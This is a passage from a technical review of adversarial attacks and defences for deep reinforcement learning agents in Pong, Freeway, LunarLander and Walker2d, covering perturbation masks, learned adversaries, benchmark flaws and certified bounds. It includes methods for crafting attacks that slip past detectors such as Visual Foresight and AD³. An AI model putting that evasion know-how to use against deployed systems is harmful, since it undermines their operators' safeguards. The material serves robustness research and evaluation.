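D is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves to other actions, and max|R| is the largest reward in a single step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. (*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the formula, which makes α 20,000.) The discounted return can't fall by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if no perturbation moves more than about 1% of the probability. A DQN agent puts all its probability on one action, so a single changed action moves all of it and makes the bound useless. The theorem is a good reason to train this way, but it doesn't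 guarantee any particular score in Pong.

Tekgul and Marchal tested DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained with this penalty at ε = 1/255, or one grey level. They also tested Visual Foresight, the frame-prediction defence. These are the average scores over ten games of Pong, where both defended agents scored 21 without an attack:

| ε | Defence | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
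| 0.01 | SA-MDP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02 | SA-MDP | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| 0.05 | SA-MDP | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| 0.05 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | −20.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |

The SA-MDP agent won every point when ε was 2.5 grey levels (about 0.01) but lost nearly every point when ε was five grey levels, so a test that stopped at 0.01 would have made it look invulnerable.

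Tekgul and Marchal report that training at a larger ε, the obvious remedy, led to poor performance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes the general difficulty that attacks used in training can be so strong that the task becomes impossible to learn, or too weak to make the agent robust.

In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the hardened agent scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for the ordinary agent. Attacks at ε = 0.02 barely lowered its score, but at ε = 0.05 all five attacks reduced it to between 20.9 and 21.1. The scores would be this close if each attack drove the agent to the same fixed behaviour, such as always moving forward. If so, that behaviour earns about 21, and the agent may have kept no useful control.

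### Signs of a weak attack

Even the perfect Pong scores at 0.01 are limited evidence, because none of the five attacks, one-step FGSM and four kinds of mask, searches hard at each state. The results at 0.02 suggest that FGSM was missing something. It did less damage than all four mask attacks, although the best fresh perturbations must do at least as much as the best mask. (Its scores varied widely over the ten games, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

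An attacker can check this by taking many small steps, restarting from random points near the state and keeping the best perturbation found. Changing the loss can matter even more, as the attacks on Walker2d through two different critics showed. If the agent still scores 21 against these stronger attacks, there is much better evidence that it is robust.

The attacker should also keep raising ε until the attack works. If the agent still behaves normally at a very large ε, either the attack has a bug or the policy ignores its input.

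Another warning sign is an attack that does less damage as ε grows. With the Visual Foresight defence, the agent scored 0.7 points under the UAP-S mask at ε = 0.01 but 9.4 at ε = 0.02. Every mask allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so the attacker could have reused the first mask. The score of 9.4 therefore overstates how well the defence works at ε = 0.02.

### When the mask gets into the agent's memory

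*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents the frame-prediction defence, which was designed for attacks that compute a new perturbation for each frame. The defence runs the policy on both the observed frame and a frame that a second network predicts from earlier frames and the agent's past actions. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it flags an attack and uses the action for the predicted frame.

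The attacker may perturb the earlier frames too. Lin and colleagues expected this to do little harm, because the attacker designs the perturbations to fool the policy, not the predictor. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, which they tested at ε = 0.003.

A fixed mask undermines this reasoning. Suppose the two-input policy has Q₁ = 2x₁ and Q₂ = x₂, and nothing in the scene moves, so the predictor repeats the last observation. If the attacker perturbs a single observation, the agent sees (0.4, 0.9) and chooses action 2. The predictor gives (0.5, 0.8), for which the policy chooses action 1. The defence detects the attack from this mismatch and takes action 1, which is correct. But if the attacker adds the mask to every observation, the last one was also (0.4, 0.9), so the prediction contains the mask too. The policy then chooses action 2 for both the observed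 and the predicted input, and the defence doesn't detect the attack.

In Tekgul and Marchal's version, the defence predicts only the newest of the four frames the policy needs. The other three come from memory and contain the mask, so even with a perfect prediction, the fallback action would still depend mostly on masked frames.

This probably explains why OSFW(U) still reduced the agent's score to −21 at ε = 0.01 despite the defence, which fully restored the score under FGSM. FGSM computes its perturbation only once the whole state is available, so the predictor may also have received clean frames in that test. The UAP masks did less damage than OSFW(U), perhaps because they are smaller for the same ε and disturb the stored frames less.

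None of these attacks accounts for the defence. An attacker who knows about it could include the predictor in the optimisation and look for a mask that makes the policy choose the same wrong action for the real and the predicted frame. More simply, they could build 100 ordinary masks and rank them by the agent's score with the defence switched on. The score of 21 under FGSM doesn't measure how well the defence would work against either approach.

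Tekgul and Marchal's defence, AD³, looks for unusual sequences of actions and ignores the images. It learns from 12 normal episodes how often each action follows each other action, uses 24 more to set a threshold, and raises an alarm if an episode departs too far from this pattern for too long. In Pong it detected all five attacks on all three agents without a false alarm. It had perfect results in 12 of 15 cases in Freeway but did worse in Breakout, where an attacked game can end before AD³ has observed enough actions. For OSFW(U) against the DQN agent in Breakout, it caught 20% of attacked episodes, and only 20% of its alarms were correct. Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings that gave the best detection scores for each game and agent, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. An attacker can also select an attack with the detector in mind, for example by rejecting every candidate that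 raises an alarm. Tekgul and Marchal accept that attacking less often could avoid detection, though they expect it to do less damage. The strategically timed attack, which needed only a quarter of the steps, suggests that the reduction in damage may be small.

### Defences that do more harm than the attack

RoAd-RL, the library and benchmark that Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, tests defences that change the observation just before it reaches the policy. It covers LunarLander, a landing task with eight inputs, and Highway, a driving task with 25. The agents use DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions). The benchmark includes three attacks at values of ε up to 0.05: FGSM; PGD, with ten steps of ε/10 and an optional random start; and JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), which changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration.

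Mohan and colleagues average the return over the values of ε and divide it by the return without an attack or defence. The table averages their results over the three attacks, so 1 means no loss and a negative number means a negative return:

| Defence | LunarLander, DQN | LunarLander, SAC | Highway, DQN | Highway, SAC | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
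| Added noise | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Mean of last 3 observations | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Median of last 5 observations | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Clipping outliers | −0.47 | −0.85 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Replacing suspicious inputs | −2.02 | −0.67 | 0.98 | 0.16 | −0.39 |

On average, these four agents did best with no defence. Mohan and colleagues conclude that one defence, averaging recent observations, performs consistently well. It helped the SAC agent in LunarLander, but it almost halved the SAC agent's return in Highway, where the attacks had done no harm.

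The table omits PPO because its results are weak evidence about robustness. In LunarLander, the PPO agent was so weak that most attacks improved its score. In Highway, its result was 1.000 for every attack and every defence, including those that badly distorted the SAC agent's observations. The PPO agent may do much the same thing there whatever it observes. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an adversary reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero but can't affect a policy that acts at random. Reporting how often an attack changes the agent's action would help distinguish a robust agent from one that ignores its observations.

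In LunarLander, PGD was weaker than FGSM against the DQN agent, which kept 85% of its return under PGD and 79% under FGSM. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that one step is enough, but PGD's step size may explain the result. Ten steps of ε/10 reach the limit only if they all go in the same direction. If the gradient at one input points up seven times and down three times, that input moves by only 0.4ε, while FGSM always moves it by the full ε. Larger steps with clipping would avoid this. The attacker could also include FGSM's perturbation among the candidates.

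RoAd-RL reports no repeated restarts or selection among candidates. Its attacks use only the policy's gradient and don't account for the defence applied afterwards, which favours defences that average successive observations. If a perturbation changes one input by +ε, −ε and +ε on three observations in a row, their average changes by only ε/3. A fixed mask adds the same amount every time, so it passes through the mean and the median unchanged. RoAd-RL includes no fixed masks, so its results don't show how these defences would do against the attacks that beat Visual Foresight.

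### Stronger attackers

Learned adversaries, such as SA-RL by Zhang and colleagues, are trained to find the most damaging attack possible, so a policy that withstands them has passed a harder test than one that withstands FGSM.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compare six attacks on the same simulated robots. They trained 17 agents with each method and report median performance. WocaR trains a policy to prefer actions that remain good under attack, and BAR is their own method. These are the returns on Walker2d with ε = 0.05:

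| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Agent's critic | Largest action difference | Newly trained critic | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| SA-MDP penalty | 4,875 | 4,907 | 5,029 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| WocaR | 4,226 | 4,347 | 4,342 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| BAR | 4,732 | 4,718 | 4,727 | 4,750 | 4,646 | 4,285 | 2,699 |

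All four agents, including the ordinary one, look robust against noise and the next two attacks. But PA-AD cuts the ordinary agent's return by 93% and the SA-MDP agent's by 80%.

Li and colleagues also show why the size of the drop in return can mislead. On the four-legged robot Ant, an agent trained against the strongest adversary lost less than 4% of its return under the worst of the six attacks, partly because it had only 1,709 points before the attack. BAR lost 44% but still had 2,825 points.

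In principle, hardening a policy doesn't have to reduce its return this much. If no allowed perturbation changes which action is truly best, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. Li and colleagues argue that training rarely finds it because a strong adversary lowers the value of every fragile policy, which blocks the paths from poor robust policies to good ones. Across four robots, training against the strongest adversary reduced attack-free return by 32% to 72%. BAR trains against a weaker adversary, which tries to change the action probabilities as much as possible rather than do the most harm.

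Learned attacks can also be badly tuned. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PA-AD with 432 settings against each of six defences and compared the strongest 5% of settings for each defence. These settings overlapped little between defences, so an attacker tuned on one defence may fail against another only because of its settings.

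They therefore test each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work had used between 30 and 216. An attacker who tries 30 settings at random has only a 26% chance of hitting one of the best 1%, compared with 89% for 216 settings. In their comparison, random searches of up to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid, though they came closer as the number of settings grew.

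Some defences did well even in this test. On Walker2d, the worst attacker reduced the score from 6,129 points to 401 when the SA-MDP penalty was used alone, but only from 4,800 to 4,444 when it was combined with WocaR. If 2,328 tuned attackers fail, that is much better evidence of robustness than if FGSM fails, but the test takes about 1,382 processor-hours for each method and robot.

The reported score is probably too high, because Andam and colleagues trained several versions of each agent and reported the one that did best against these same attackers. A mask's score would be inflated in the same way if it were tested on the episodes used to select it. They also summarise each attacker's 1,000 episodes by the interquartile mean, which drops the worst quarter, so their "worst case" refers to the most damaging attacker rather than the worst episode.

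### Certified bounds

Even if many attacks fail, a better one may succeed. A certified bound can rule this out for a given state, because it is a limit that the network's outputs can't exceed under any perturbation within ε.

Suppose a policy has one input x and the Q-values Q₁ = 2x and Q₂ = x + 0.3. At x = 0.5 they are 1.0 and 0.8, so the agent takes action 1. If an attack can change x by at most ε = 0.05, Q₁ is at least 0.9 and Q₂ is at most 0.85, which proves that no attack can change the action. With ε = 0.1, Q₁ could fall to 0.8 and Q₂ could rise to 0.9, so the proof fails. But no attack works either, because both values depend on the same x and rise and fall together. Action 2 overtakes action 1 only when x falls below 0.3, which takes an ε of more than 0.2.

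This calculation certifies the action up to an ε of about 0.067, and attacks succeed above 0.2. Between these values, attacks fail because no allowed perturbation changes the action, but the bound can't prove this. Tighter bounds and stronger attacks both narrow the gap. If a bound certifies the agent's action in every state of an episode, no attack within ε can change that episode, but a single uncertified state removes this guarantee.

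Andam and colleagues used such bounds to check the noisy gradient search (SGLD) that SA-MDP training can use to find the worst perturbation. During training, the search shifted the policy's actions by far less than the certified limit. They also found an error in the original code, which many later projects had copied. Early in training, when ε is small, the error makes the steps so small that the search barely leaves its starting point, where the gradient is zero. The penalty then looks small because the search has failed, even if the policy is still vulnerable. Power iteration, a different method, got closer to the certified limit in one step than SGLD did in ten, so at least part of the gap came from a weak search rather than a loose bound.
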